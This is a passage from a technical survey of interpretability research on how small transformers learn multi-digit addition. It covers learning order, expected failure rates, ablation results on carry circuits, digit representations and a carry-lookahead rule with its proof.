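### The order in which the model learns

The subtasks differ in how often they matter, so Quirke and Barez expected the model to learn digit sum first, then use-carry, then use-sum-9. To check, they divided the training questions into three groups by the most complex subtask each question needed, and plotted each group's loss separately for each digit.

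For A_1, A_2 and A_3, the loss on the digit-sum and use-carry groups began at the same high level. Both then fell quickly, with use-carry lagging behind, and finally declined slowly together. The use-sum-9 curve was much noisier, which the paper attributes to the long cascades in that group. The paper suggests that the three phases correspond to memorisation, discovery of the algorithm and cleanup. Memorisation seems an odd name for the first phase, because the model almost never saw the same question twice.

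The lag supports the claim that the model learns digit sums before carries, but it doesn't show that separate components do the two jobs. Quirke and Barez take it as a sign that the model learns the two subtasks separately, and later match them to different heads. The mix of training questions is a simpler reason to expect a lag. Their training data, to which they had added extra cascades, consisted of 61% digit-sum questions, 33% use-carry questions and 6% use-sum-9 questions. A model that can compute the digit sum but hasn't learned anything about carries would minimize its loss by giving the digit sum a probability of about 0.61 and the next digit up about 0.39. Its loss would then be about 0.5 on the digit-sum group and 0.9 on the other two.

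Findings differ more on the order in which the model learns the answer digits. Quirke and Barez found that it learned the units digit much faster than the others, whereas Nanda and Lieberum had seen a similar one-layer model learn the leading digits first.

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) studied sums of four numbers below 1000 in six-layer models with about 10.6 million parameters. The models learned the digits in order from highest to units, even when they had to write the units digit first, as in the school method.

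Zhao and colleagues explain this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Under random sampling, knowing a single input digit helps predict the leading digit of the answer but none of the lower ones. The same is true when adding two numbers. A_5 is 1 in 95% of five-digit sums when D_4 is 9, but in only 5% when D_4 is 0. If D_0 is 9, A_0 is equally likely to be any digit. A network can therefore start getting better at predicting the leading digit before it has learned to combine digits.

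They also tested whether learning the lower digits depends on the higher ones. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3, the model failed to learn the lower digits or learned them only after a very long delay. Random labels might disrupt training in other ways, so they also trained a model on correct answers with no training signal for the thousands digit. Its error on the three lower digits stayed near 90%, the rate for random guessing. This seems to conflict with Quirke and Barez's conclusion, based on their loss curves, that the model learns digits semi-independently. However, adding four numbers is a harder task, since knowing three of the four units digits doesn't help predict the units digit of the answer.

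The number of operands can't explain the whole disagreement, because Nanda and Lieberum also used two. Part of it may depend on whether learning a digit first means being first to improve or first to become perfect. The leading digit can start to improve early because of its shortcut, then take a long time to become perfect because the last few cases require cascades. The units digit has no shortcut, but the model has nothing more to learn about it once it can add a pair, so it could become perfect first even if the leading digit starts improving earlier.

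### The 2026 repetition

In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues applied the same decomposition to their own one-layer models. They kept digit sum, make-carry and sum-is-nine, and renamed use-sum-9 "use carry and further carry". They also wrote the algorithm as a single formula, in which // means division with the remainder dropped:

```
A_n = (D_n + D'_n)
      + (D_(n-1) + D'_(n-1)) // 10
      + ((D_(n-2) + D'_(n-2)) // 10 + (D_(n-1) + D'_(n-1)) mod 10) // 10
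```

The last line equals 1 only if the digits at place n − 1 sum to 9 and the digits at place n − 2 make a carry. This gives use-sum-9 without an explicit test for nine. The formula's result must finally be reduced modulo 10, since otherwise 7+8 would give 15 as an answer digit.

The replication used a simpler training set-up than the original. It drew every digit at random, added no extra cascades, and ran for 5,000 steps of 64 questions each, or 320,000 questions in total. The loss curves were much the same. The units digit converged fastest, the digit-sum loss fell before the use-carry loss, and the curve for carries through a nine was the noisiest. So the original's enriched training data doesn't seem to have caused its learning order.

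The repetition adds little evidence about which component does what. For addition, Qiu and colleagues assign subtasks to heads based on attention maps. The ablations they report by subtask are for a model that multiplies a long number by a single digit. In that model, removing one head raised the loss on basic products from 0.000 to 5.552, while removing either of the others raised it to less than 0.7. Like the result in the original addition model, this shows which head the model needs for a type of question, but not what the head writes.

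### How often the algorithm should fail

The pseudocode fails when one pair of digits sums to ten or more and the pairs in the next two higher places each sum to nine. In random sums, the predicted probability of this at any three neighbouring places is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.0045.

In a five-digit sum, the pair that reaches ten can be at place 0, 1 or 2, which makes A_3, A_4 or A_5 wrong, respectively. No two of these cases can occur in the same sum, because one pair would have to both sum to nine and reach ten. The total probability is therefore 3 × 0.0045 = 0.0135, or 1.35%.

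The same reasoning gives the failure rate for a model that has only some of the subtasks. Without sum-is-nine, the model makes an error whenever a digit pair sums to nine and the pair to its right sums to ten or more. This has a probability of 0.045 at each of four positions. Three combinations of two such errors can occur together, so the total failure rate is 4 × 0.045 − 3 × 0.045² = 0.174.

| Subtasks in use | A sum fails if it contains | Share of random five-digit sums |
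|---|---|---|
| digit sum | any pair that reaches ten | 95.0% |
| digit sum, make-carry | one nine directly above such a pair | 17.4% |
| digit sum, make-carry, sum-is-nine | two nines directly above such a pair | 1.35% |

Longer numbers offer more places for a failure. The full algorithm would fail on about 3.6% of ten-digit sums and 5.7% of fifteen-digit sums.

The figure of about 99% for the one-layer model's accuracy comes from *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), an earlier version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. The current version reports a more exact failure rate of 1.26% for a reproduction of the five-digit model (12,621 failures per million questions, 95% confidence interval 1.24% to 1.28%).

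The comparison with 1.35% is fair only if the test questions were random. The training questions weren't random, because Quirke and colleagues altered 60% of them to make rare cases more common. For addition, they changed a random subset of one number's digits so that those digit pairs summed to nine. If each place had an even chance of selection, the full algorithm would fail on about 20% of the altered sums and about 13% of the whole training mix. The measured rate is a tenth of that 13%, so the test questions were very probably random or close to it.

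On that assumption, the predicted failure rate of 1.35% is close to the measured 1.26%. The difference is still several times larger than chance would produce in a million questions, so the model must get some of these cascades right. It plausibly does so at the leading digit, A_5. The pseudocode uses only the pairs at places 4 and 3 for A_5, because the pair at place 5 is always 0+0. In the retrained model, however, A_5 depended on all three heads. If the third head supplied the pair at place 2 and the model made full use of it, the failure rate would fall to 2 × 0.0045 = 0.9%. The measured rate is between 0.9% and 1.35%, as it would be if the model used the extra pair only some of the time.

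The final training losses in the original paper fit the algorithm less well. Under the algorithm, A_3, A_4 and A_5 should be the hardest digits, but Quirke and Barez report losses of 0.003 for A_3, less than 0.001 for A_4 and A_5, and 0.046 for A_1, which needs only two pairs. They also report a higher loss on questions that need only digit sums (0.021) than on those that need a carry through a nine (less than 0.001). They consider the losses by question type uninformative because the types differ so much in frequency. The real problem may be small samples. If the figures describe one training batch of 64 questions, a single answer with a loss of 3 could produce an average of 0.046. The count of a million questions deserves much more weight than these losses.

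The one-layer model appears to compute more than digit sum and make-carry, the only two subtasks Quirke and colleagues attribute to it. They give 144+56 as a sum that such a model gets wrong, but Quirke and Barez found that their model could handle 45+55, which has the same structure: one digit pair that sums to nine, immediately to the left of a pair that reaches ten. A model with only those two subtasks would fail on 17.4% of random sums, almost fourteen times the measured rate, and on even more if the test set contained extra cascades. The earlier version of the later paper also describes the one-layer model as able to pass a carry up to two digits across, which requires some treatment of nines.

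Even the one-head model of Qiu and colleagues reaches 89.1% accuracy. If that figure counts whole answers, it is higher than 82.6%, the most that digit sum and make-carry can achieve.

The model's wrong answers would be a sharper test than its failure rate. The current version of the later paper illustrates the one-layer model's weakness with 555+446 and gives the result as 0901, which is what digit sum and make-carry alone produce. The pseudocode of Quirke and Barez gives a different wrong answer, 0001, because it can take the carry through the tens but not through the hundreds.

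## Two-layer models that decide on a carry and then add it

In a one-layer model, the MLP at each answer position receives raw digits and must compute the digit sum, the carry and the final digit in one step. A two-layer model can divide this work. Its first layer can add each digit pair and record whether the total reaches ten, and attention heads in the second layer can pass that information to the next higher place. Kruthoff found that two-layer models trained on three-digit sums work this way, with separate parts of the network for adding the digits, classifying the totals, finding where a carry is due, and adding the one.

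The models are encoder-only, so they output all three answer digits at once. Each has two attention heads per layer, vectors with 128 entries and about 200,000 parameters. Kruthoff trained six from different random starting values on 150,150 of the 500,500 possible sums, and all six reached perfect accuracy.

### Five classes of sum

Because the total stays below 1000, only the tens pair and the units pair can produce a carry. Kruthoff divides the sums into five classes according to how carries arise in those two pairs. The counts below are calculated from the numbers of digit pairs that total 8 or less, exactly 9, and 10 or more.

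| Class | Example | Answer digits that receive a carry | Sums | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no carry | 123+456 = 579 | none | 166,375 | 33.2% |
| carry from the tens only | 152+263 = 415 | hundreds | 111,375 | 22.3% |
| carry from the units only | 125+348 = 473 | tens | 111,375 | 22.3% |
| both pairs reach ten | 178+456 = 634 | hundreds and tens | 91,125 | 18.2% |
| carry through a nine | 148+257 = 405 | hundreds and tens | 20,250 | 4.0% |

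The units digit of the answer never receives a carry, so it is a useful control. Removing a component that deals only with carries should not change the units digit.

### One sum through the four steps

The sum 148+257 needs every part of the method, because its three digit pairs fall into three different groups.

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pair | 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 | 8 and 7 |
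| 1. First-layer attention: total | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 2. First-layer MLP: group | below nine | nine | ten or more |
| 3. Second-layer attention: carry due? | yes | yes | no |
| 4. Last MLP: answer digit | 4 | 0 | 5 |

In the first step, the heads form the staircase pattern and the skip connection completes the addition. Kruthoff ran PCA on 20,000 random sums and found that the main direction of variation after this step separates digit pairs that sum to ten or more from pairs that don't. This separation doesn't require a nonlinear step. If the vectors for the ten digits lie roughly in order of size along some direction, then adding two of them gives a point whose position along that direction reflects the digits' total, and a threshold between 9 and 10 separates the two groups.

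The first MLP then makes the groups cluster more tightly. At the tens and the units, a second direction now separates the nines from the other groups. Kruthoff attributes this to the fact that a digit sum of 9 can come only from a total of 9, whereas a digit sum of 3 can come from 3 or 13. Nine is also the only total for which the carry depends on the column to the right. In these sums that matters only at the tens, but an MLP applies the same weights at every position, so the units could show the same separation as a by-product.

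In the second layer, one head gives each output position information about its own digit pair, and the other gives it information about lower places. The vectors, which had grouped by whether their own pair reaches ten, now group by whether the answer digit needs a carry.

The hundreds digit of 148+257 is the difficult case, because its carry depends on two lower pairs at once. A weighted sum could settle it. Let the tens pair count 0 if it totals 8 or less, 1 if it totals nine and 2 if it reaches ten, and let the units pair count 1 if it reaches ten and 0 otherwise. The hundreds digit needs a carry exactly when the two counts add up to 2 or more:

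| Tens pair | Units pair below ten | Units pair ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | **2** |
| 10 or more | **2** | **3** |

Attention outputs are weighted sums, and the three groups from the first layer would supply the counts, so the model could implement this scheme, though it may use another. Kruthoff's attention maps differ slightly between the classes, which suggests that the head can also shift its attention depending on the digits.

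After the last MLP, the vectors cluster by answer digit, whatever class the sum belongs to. All six runs have the same overall structure, although in some the direction that separates carries from non-carries is not among the two largest. For the third and fourth steps, Kruthoff also used ablations to check that the model relies on this information.

### What happens without the decision head or the last MLP

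Kruthoff zeroed the two second-layer heads one at a time, found that one always mattered more than the other, and called the more important one the decision head. A separate experiment zeroed the output of the last MLP.

An ordinary accuracy score would show only that the damaged models make mistakes, so Kruthoff also calculated a "corrected" accuracy for each digit, by changing the model's digit by one before comparing it with the right answer. The correction subtracts one where no carry is due, to catch needless carries, and adds one where a carry is due, to catch missing carries. If the two scores add up to 1, every wrong digit is off by exactly one in the expected direction.

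These are the averages over the six runs, with the corrected accuracy in the columns marked "off by one":

| Class | Digit | Carry due? | No decision head: correct | Off by one | No last MLP: correct | Off by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no carry | hundreds | no | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| no carry | tens | no | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| tens only | hundreds | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
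| tens only | tens | no | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| units only | hundreds | no | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| units only | tens | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| both | hundreds | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| both | tens | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| through a nine | hundreds | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| through a nine | tens | yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Without the decision head, the models still add every carry that is due, but they sometimes add needless ones too. They might answer 123+456 correctly as 579, or wrongly as 589, 679 or 689. The units digit is always right. Without the last MLP, the models mostly get a digit right when no carry is due and fail to add the carry when one is. Their typical answer to 148+257 is therefore 395, the result of adding each column without carrying. The units digit is still right 96% to 99% of the time.

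The second result is clearer. The damaged model writes 5 for 8+7, which shows that the model has already added the digits modulo 10 before the last MLP acts. The first MLP probably does most of the reduction modulo 10, because it is the only nonlinear component before that point apart from the attention weights and the normalisation steps. The last MLP then only needs to add one to some digits.

A second experiment on the last MLP supports this less directly. Kruthoff took sums with the same answer digit and measured how similar their vectors were before and after the MLP. The range of similarities shrank to 42% of its earlier size at the hundreds, 13% at the tens and 28% at the units, so the MLP draws together the vectors of sums that share an answer digit. Some of this effect must come from something other than adding a carry, because it also occurs at the units, where there is never a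 carry to add.

### How to read the decision-head result

Oddly, removing the head that supposedly supplies the carry never makes a carry go missing. Kruthoff thinks the model becomes unsure without the head and sometimes adds a one it shouldn't. The averages near one half are consistent with random guessing, but the spread between runs is about 0.38, so some models without the head must add needless carries most of the time and others only rarely. That looks more like a different default in each model than like uncertainty.

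The default may partly depend on the choice of replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component's output. Suppose that the decision head normally writes a positive number for "carry" and a larger negative number for "no carry", and that the rest of the vector favours a carry. Zeroing the head then removes the only thing preventing a carry. Replacing its output with the average might produce missing carries as well. The direction of the errors is therefore weak evidence about the head's role, much weaker than the fact that they are all carry errors and never affect the units digit.

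The PCA plots fit this too. After Kruthoff removed the decision head, sums that carried only from the tens overlapped at the tens digit with sums in which both pairs reach ten. These two classes differ only in the units, so the model had lost the information about that place. Removing the other head changed the plots but left the classes separate. In several runs, however, this information also travelled by routes other than the decision head.

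A sharper test would copy the head's output from a sum with a carry into a sum without one, with the same digit pair at the current place, and check whether the answer digit goes up by one. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) reports a test of this kind on six-layer models that multiply two four-digit numbers, where the carry into a column can be as large as 30. The models write a space before each digit and predict the digit from that space. The best model got 89% of products right, compared with 1% for a model trained without the spaces.

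After the fourth layer, the vectors at the thousands digit's space lie on a ring, ordered by the size of the incoming carry. After the sixth layer, they group by answer digit. For the patching test, Satariyan and colleagues paired problems whose thousands columns had the same or nearly the same sum before the carry, but where the incoming carry was 5 in one problem and 10 in the other. Copying the vector at that space from one problem to the other after the fifth layer changed the answer digit to the one implied by the other problem's carry in 84% of cases. Copying the vector at any other position had almost no effect.

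A model for a harder task also holds the carry first and turns it into a digit at the end. The evidence for this comes from patching, and it is also incomplete. Because the column sums match, the copied vector might contain the column sum plus the carry rather than the carry alone. Satariyan and colleagues also haven't identified the heads that move the carry.

Their results also raise a question about Kruthoff's corrected accuracy. Nearly all the errors their models still make are off by one, and they suggest that either the carry is off by one or the model represents digits on a circle, where any small disturbance changes a digit to a neighbouring one. The circular code doesn't explain Kruthoff's table very well. General damage to it should push digits both up and down, whether or not a carry is due, and should affect the units too. In Kruthoff's models the digits move down where a carry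 is due and up where it isn't, and the units hardly change.

### The carry neurons

A neuron in an MLP is one of the values the MLP computes between its two matrices. The last MLP has 128 neurons. To find those responsible for carrying, Kruthoff compared their activity across the five classes and counted a neuron as a carry neuron if it was more active for any class with a carry than for the no-carry class. In the two-layer model Kruthoff describes in most detail, about 86 neurons met this criterion.

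Zeroing only these neurons removed the ability to carry and nothing else. The model still got every digit that needed no carry right, but it got every digit that needed one wrong, and adding one always corrected it. Removing the whole MLP also caused some needless carries, so the other 42 or so neurons evidently do something useful for sums without carries.

The count of 86 neurons is weak evidence of a role in carrying because the criterion is loose. A neuron qualifies if it is even slightly more active for any one of four classes than for the no-carry class. If the neurons' activity were unrelated to carrying, the no-carry class would rank highest for only one neuron in five, and the criterion would select about 102 of the 128. The evidence that these neurons matter for carrying comes from the ablation, and it would be stronger with a comparison to ablating 86 randomly chosen neurons.

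Kruthoff also found the neurons using singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the main directions in a matrix much as PCA finds them in a set of points. The leading direction in the weights that feed into the last MLP tracks carrying. The most active neurons lie mainly at one end of this direction when a digit needs a carry, and mainly at the other end when it doesn't.

The specialisation begins early in training. Kruthoff tested the model from each epoch (one pass through the training data) without its last MLP, and compared its accuracy on the five classes with the pattern expected from a model that cannot carry. The match started to improve at a visible kink in the test loss, and the correlation reached 0.98 by epoch 1000.

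### Digits on a pentagon

In some models, the vectors that enter the last MLP are arranged in a way that suggests how it might add the carried one. At the tens digit, after the second layer's attention, PCA shows five clusters at the corners of a pentagon. Each cluster holds two digits that are five apart, in this order around the pentagon: 0 and 5, 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, 4 and 9.

A simple formula gives this arrangement:

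```
digit d  →  ( cos(2πd/5), sin(2πd/5) )
```

Each step from one digit to the next is a turn of 72 degrees, so five steps make a full circle and d and d + 5 land on the same point. The model needs at least one more direction to tell the two digits apart. In Kruthoff's model, a third direction separates 0–4 from 5–9 and also separates sums that need a carry from those that don't.

Sums with a carry form a second pentagon, rotated by one corner relative to the first, as expected if the vectors still encode the digit sum at this stage. In 148+257, the tens digit of the answer is 0, but before the last MLP its vector should sit at the corner for 4 and 9, because the digit sum is 9. Adding the carry then turns the pentagon by one corner. Going from 4 to 5 or from 9 to 0 also crosses from one half of the digits to the other, which involves the third direction.

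Bai and colleagues found a similar structure in their multiplication model. The digits form a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other, stacked so that corresponding corners differ by five. Bai and colleagues explain the prism with Fourier components, which are waves that repeat over the digits. A wave that repeats every five digits gives the position on the pentagon, and one that alternates between even and odd digits gives the level. No two digits share both values, so together they identify the digit. Kruthoff's model splits the digits into low and high instead of even and odd, which works equally well when combined with the position on the pentagon.

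Kruthoff reports that the pentagon appeared in several models, including a rough version in decoder-only ones. The evidence comes from PCA and doesn't include a test that rotates a vector by 72 degrees and checks the answer, so the rotation is a plausible but unconfirmed account of what the last MLP does with these vectors.

### Comparison with a full adder

Kruthoff compares the two-layer model to a full adder, the standard electronic circuit for adding two binary digits and an incoming carry. A full adder consists of two half adders. The first adds the two digits a and b, and the second adds the incoming carry to the result:

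```
s'    = a XOR b
s     = s' XOR c_in
c_out = (a AND b) OR (s' AND c_in)
```

XOR adds its two inputs modulo 2, giving 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The intermediate value s' corresponds to the digit sum. In Kruthoff's comparison, the first layer is the first half adder, the last MLP is the second XOR, and the second layer's attention is the remaining circuitry, which moves carries to the places that need them. Removing the last MLP is like connecting s' directly to the output s, and the model does write the digit sum when that MLP is removed.

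Kruthoff suggests a leaky XOR for the decision head, a gate that outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1 and sometimes when both are 0. This doesn't quite fit, because such a gate would give the wrong result when a carry is added to an s' of 1, the binary counterpart of adding a carry to a nine, and the damaged transformer always gets those digits right. A closer match is a faulty carry wire that delivers every carry that is due and some that aren't.

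The model also differs from a chain of full adders in timing. In the chain, each adder needs the carry from the one below before it can finish. The transformer's second layer computes all three answer digits at once, so it has to use the tens and units together to find the carry into the hundreds. This makes the model more like a carry-lookahead adder, a faster circuit that first labels each place by whether it produces a carry or passes one on, then combines the labels. The three groups that the first MLP forms are the decimal version of these labels.

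### Other training settings and architectures

Kruthoff repeated the analysis with different amounts of training data, wider MLPs, a third layer, a decoder-only architecture and four-digit numbers. The last MLP added the carried one in nearly every case, but removing the whole MLP didn't always show this. In most runs with a wide MLP, and in five of the six runs without weight decay, removing it also hurt performance on sums without carries, and the effect became clear only after Kruthoff picked out the carry neurons.

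| Two-layer model | Neurons in the last MLP | Carry neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| main example | 128 | about 86 | 67% |
| 10% of the sums for training | 128 | about 64 | 50% |
| wider MLP | 512 | about 282 | 55% |
| widest MLP | 1024 | about 650 | 63% |
| decoder-only | 128 | about 92 | 72% |
| four-digit sums | 128 | about 94 | 73% |

The number of carry neurons grows with the width of the MLP, so carrying doesn't seem to need a fixed number of them. The separation is less complete in some of these models. When 10% of the sums were used for training, zeroing the selected neurons left 57% of the carries in place. In the model with 512 neurons, between 3% and 23% of the digits that needed a carry were still right.

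The role of the second layer's attention varies more. In one of the runs with less training data, the first layer's attention already transferred information from the place below, and the second layer's attention didn't separate sums that needed a carry from those that didn't. The last MLP still added the one. This run also reached perfect accuracy, so the third step doesn't have to happen where Kruthoff places it.

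Three-layer models spread the carry decision further. Removing any one head from the last two layers had little effect. In some runs, the familiar needless carries appeared only after Kruthoff removed all of the second layer's attention and one head in the third. Removing the last MLP mostly had the usual effect, but when a carry reached a tens pair that summed to nine, the damaged model still wrote the correct 0 in 99% of cases, whereas the two-layer models never did. An earlier part of the network must therefore add that carry.

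The decoder-only models use the two-step route for bringing digits together. They also have a head that decides whether to carry and a final MLP that adds the carried one. Without that MLP, they got 25–30% of the hundreds digits right when a carry was due, while the encoder-only models got 12–14% right.

Other studies give some support for the order of the steps. The sparse model of Draye and colleagues also pairs digits in its first layer and attends to carries in its second. In larger decoder-only models, Quirke and colleagues found that the model combines the carry and the digit sum at the answer position, as in Kruthoff's fourth step. They found no counterpart to the decision head. Several heads deliver the carry in their models, and no single one is necessary. Kruthoff also reports partial signs of the same separation of steps in three large language models.

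Kruthoff extended the method to six-digit sums with priming, which adds a few long examples to a training set of short ones. The technique comes from *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023). With 100 six-digit sums among 150,150 three-digit ones, the model reached 93% accuracy on six digits, compared with 10–15% without them. The primed model had clear six-step staircases and separated sums by whether they needed a carry, but removing its last MLP no longer produced errors that were simply missing carries.

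### At most one nine

The three-digit task is a weak test of cascades. In the longest possible cascade, a carry starts at the units, passes through the tens because the digits there sum to nine, and ends at the hundreds. Only 4% of the sums contain one.

A model that computed digit sums and make-carry but ignored nines would get the other 96% right. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that large language models rely on a similar shortcut, looking only one digit ahead, which works fairly well for sums of two numbers. The perfect accuracy Kruthoff reports rules out this shortcut for the two-layer models, as does the separate score for carries through a nine.

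Perfect accuracy on Kruthoff's three-digit sums doesn't show that a model has a general way to resolve carries. The pseudocode of Quirke and Barez, which checks two lower pairs for each answer digit, would also answer every sum correctly, because the hundreds digit has only two pairs below it. A model could therefore score perfectly with a rule that handles a carry through one pair summing to nine but not through two.

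One of the thirteen classes in the four-digit run consists of sums such as 1448+2557 = 4005, where the carry from the units passes through two digit pairs that each add up to nine. These make up about 0.4% of the four-digit sums, and the two-pair rule gets all of them wrong. Kruthoff's model got them right, so it uses digits further to the right than that rule does. But this is a single run, and a cascade through two pairs is still short.

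Longer cascades could be harder in a way these tests can't reveal. In the weighted-sum scheme for the hundreds digit, the tens and the units could have equal weight. With one more place, the highest of the lower pairs needs twice the weight of the others, so that a pair that reaches ten outweighs anything below it. The weight doubles again with each further place. For the leading digit of a ten-digit sum, the highest pair would need 256 times the weight of the units, and the model would have to detect a difference of one unit in a total that can exceed a thousand, so a network could handle one or two nines this way and still fail on nine.

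Quirke and colleagues trained their models on longer sums with extra cascades. Two layers with two heads, the same number of heads as in Kruthoff's models, did not bring the loss down. The smallest model that did had two layers and three heads. Their models are decoder-only, so the comparison with Kruthoff's isn't exact, but the result gives some reason to doubt that one decision head and one supporting head would be enough for longer sums.

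## An exact rule for resolving cascades from left to right

The one-layer model uses at most three neighbouring pairs for each answer digit, so two nines in a row are enough to make it fail. A rule that works for numbers of any length can't check only a fixed number of lower pairs. Quirke and colleagues propose such a rule for their models with at least two layers. The rule is ordinary arithmetic, so whether it is correct doesn't depend on whether any network uses it.

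### Three carry states instead of two

Make-carry gives the same "no" for 3+4, which never produces a carry, and for 5+4, which passes one on. The three-way carry state, ST, keeps these apart:

```
ST_n = 0   if D_n + D'_n ≤ 8
ST_n = 1   if D_n + D'_n ≥ 10
ST_n = U   if D_n + D'_n = 9     (U for uncertain)
```

This is the same information that make-carry and sum-is-nine give together.

The units pair is an exception because nothing can carry into it. If it totals nine, it produces no carry, so ST_0 is 0 instead of U. The definition that Quirke and colleagues print wrongly adds "or n = 0" to the condition for 0. Read literally, that sets ST_0 to 0 for every units pair, including 5+8, and 555+448 would come out as 0993. Their own example, 555+448 = 1003, requires ST_0 to be 1 when the units pair totals ten or more, so the clause is surely a misprint.

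The states of two neighbouring places combine by a rule called TriAdd, in which x belongs to the higher place and y to the lower:

```
TriAdd(x, y) = x   if x is 0 or 1
TriAdd(x, y) = y   if x is U
```

Despite the name, TriAdd adds nothing. It keeps the higher value unless that value is uncertain, and then takes the lower one. Applying it from the units upwards gives the resolved carry, SV, which is the true carry out of each place. With SA_n for the digit sum, the whole method is:

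```
SV_0 = ST_0
SV_n = TriAdd(ST_n, SV_(n-1))
A_n  = (SA_n + SV_(n-1)) mod 10
```

For the units digit, SV_(-1) is 0. The digits above the top pair count as 0+0, so the leading digit of the answer is the last resolved carry.

### The rule on 555+448

The hundreds and the tens both total nine, and the units total 13:

| Place | Digit pair | SA | ST | SV | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0 | – | – | 0 + SV_2 = 1 |
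| 2 | 5+4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | 9 + SV_1 = 10, so 0 |
| 1 | 5+4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | 9 + SV_0 = 10, so 0 |
| 0 | 5+8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The SV column is read from the bottom. The units have a definite value of 1, which determines the tens, and the tens determine the hundreds. The answer is 1003.

### Why the rule is always right

The proof compares SV_n with the true carry c_n from the school method, working up from the units place. The units place has no incoming carry, so c_0 is 1 exactly when the two digits sum to ten or more, which is also exactly when ST_0 is 1.

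Now suppose that SV_(n-1) equals c_(n-1). The true carry c_n is 0 if the pair at place n totals 8 or less and 1 if it totals 10 or more. In both cases TriAdd returns ST_n, which equals c_n. If the pair totals 9, c_n equals c_(n-1), and TriAdd returns SV_(n-1), which equals c_(n-1) by assumption.

In every case SV_n = c_n. The answer digit is therefore also right, because reducing D_n + D'_n modulo 10 before adding the carry doesn't change the final remainder modulo 10.

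Quirke and colleagues also ran the algorithm as a Python program on one million additions and found no errors. This is a good check on the program, but the proof covers cases that a test of this size could easily miss. For example, the chance that a million random ten-digit sums include even one carry that starts at the units and passes through all nine higher pairs is about 1 in 2,200.

### Any grouping, but only one order

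TriAdd is associative, which means that in a chain of three or more values it doesn't matter which neighbours one combines first. With x∘y as shorthand for TriAdd(x, y), the claim is that

```
(x∘y)∘z = x∘(y∘z)
```

If x is 0 or 1, both sides equal x. If x is U, both sides equal y∘z. These two cases cover all 27 combinations. U is also the identity of the operation, as 0 is for addition, because U∘y is y by definition and x∘U is x whether x is 0, 1 or U. So a chain of any length takes the value of its highest member that isn't U, wherever the brackets go.

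The order of the places matters. In 25+17 = 42, the tens have state 0 and the units have state 1, and 0∘1 = 0, so nothing carries out of the tens. Swapping the columns gives 52+71 = 123, where 1∘0 = 1, so a 1 carries out of the tens.

Ladner and Fischer (1980), in *Parallel Prefix Computation*, make the associativity obvious by treating each binary digit pair as a function from the incoming carry to the outgoing carry. State 0 is the function that always returns 0, state 1 always returns 1, and U returns its input. Combining two places means applying one function after the other, and function composition is always associative. The only other function from one binary value to another reverses its input, and addition never needs it because an extra incoming carry can't prevent an outgoing one.

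A small change in the definition can easily break associativity. In the 2024 version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues define TriAdd to return "no carry" when both values are uncertain. This works from the units upwards, because the lower value is always settled by the time the rule uses it. It fails from the left on 555+448, because the hundreds and tens combine to "no carry" and the carry from the units can no longer change that result. An appendix to the same version has a different table, which leaves a sum of nine uncertain even when the pair below it can't carry. Applied from the left to 514+418, that table gives 1932 instead of 932, because it lets the carry from the units affect the hundreds even though the tens digits total only 2.

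### Starting from the highest pair

The school method starts at the units, but a model that reads and writes from left to right meets the highest places first. Associativity allows the calculation to follow the same direction. One can keep a provisional value for every carry that the answer will need and update it as each pair arrives:

| Pair just read | ST | Carry out of hundreds | Carry out of tens | Carry out of units |
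|---|---|---|---|---|
| hundreds, 5+4 | U | U | | |
| tens, 5+4 | U | U | U | |
| units, 5+8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Once a value becomes 0 or 1, it never changes, and any later pair that doesn't total nine determines every value that is still undecided. The two highest pairs determine the leading answer digit in 99% of random sums.

A model that writes from the left can also use the answer digits it has already written. Comparing A_n with the digit sum at place n shows whether a carry came in from place n − 1. If the digits at place n − 1 sum to nine, the carry into that place must equal the carry out of it, so the model can find the next answer digit without a new search. The leading digit is the hardest because no answer digit comes before it.

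### The same rule in adder circuits

Designers of computer hardware have used this scheme for decades in carry-lookahead adders. *Arithmetic Circuits*, a textbook chapter on the subject, calls the three states kill, generate and propagate:

| State | Decimal pair | Binary pair | Hardware name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | totals 8 or less | 0+0 | kill |
| 1 | totals 10 or more | 1+1 | generate |
| U | totals 9 | 0+1 or 1+0 | propagate |

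The chapter's table for combining two neighbouring places has the same nine entries as TriAdd. Its treatment of the units is neater, because it puts a fixed "kill" below the lowest pair rather than making an exception for that pair. Every chain then ends in a definite value, and "propagate" can never be the final result. In the notation used here, ST_0 could then stay U when the units digits sum to nine, and SV_n would be ST_n∘...∘ST_0∘0.

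Brent and Kung (1982), in *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders*, store each state as two bits, g for generate and p for propagate. Their combining rule is

```
(g, p) ∘ (g', p') = ( g OR (p AND g'),  p AND p' )
```

This is the same operation as TriAdd if 0 is written as (0, 0), 1 as (1, 0) and U as (0, 1). The bits g and p are the binary versions of make-carry and sum-is-nine. Handling cascades carefully matters more in hardware, because half of all random pairs of bits propagate a carry, compared with a tenth of random pairs of decimal digits.

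The addition algorithm that Quirke and colleagues describe as novel was already known, though the claim that transformers learn it from examples is new. The older literature is useful here because it shows how many steps the algorithm takes.

### How many steps n digits need

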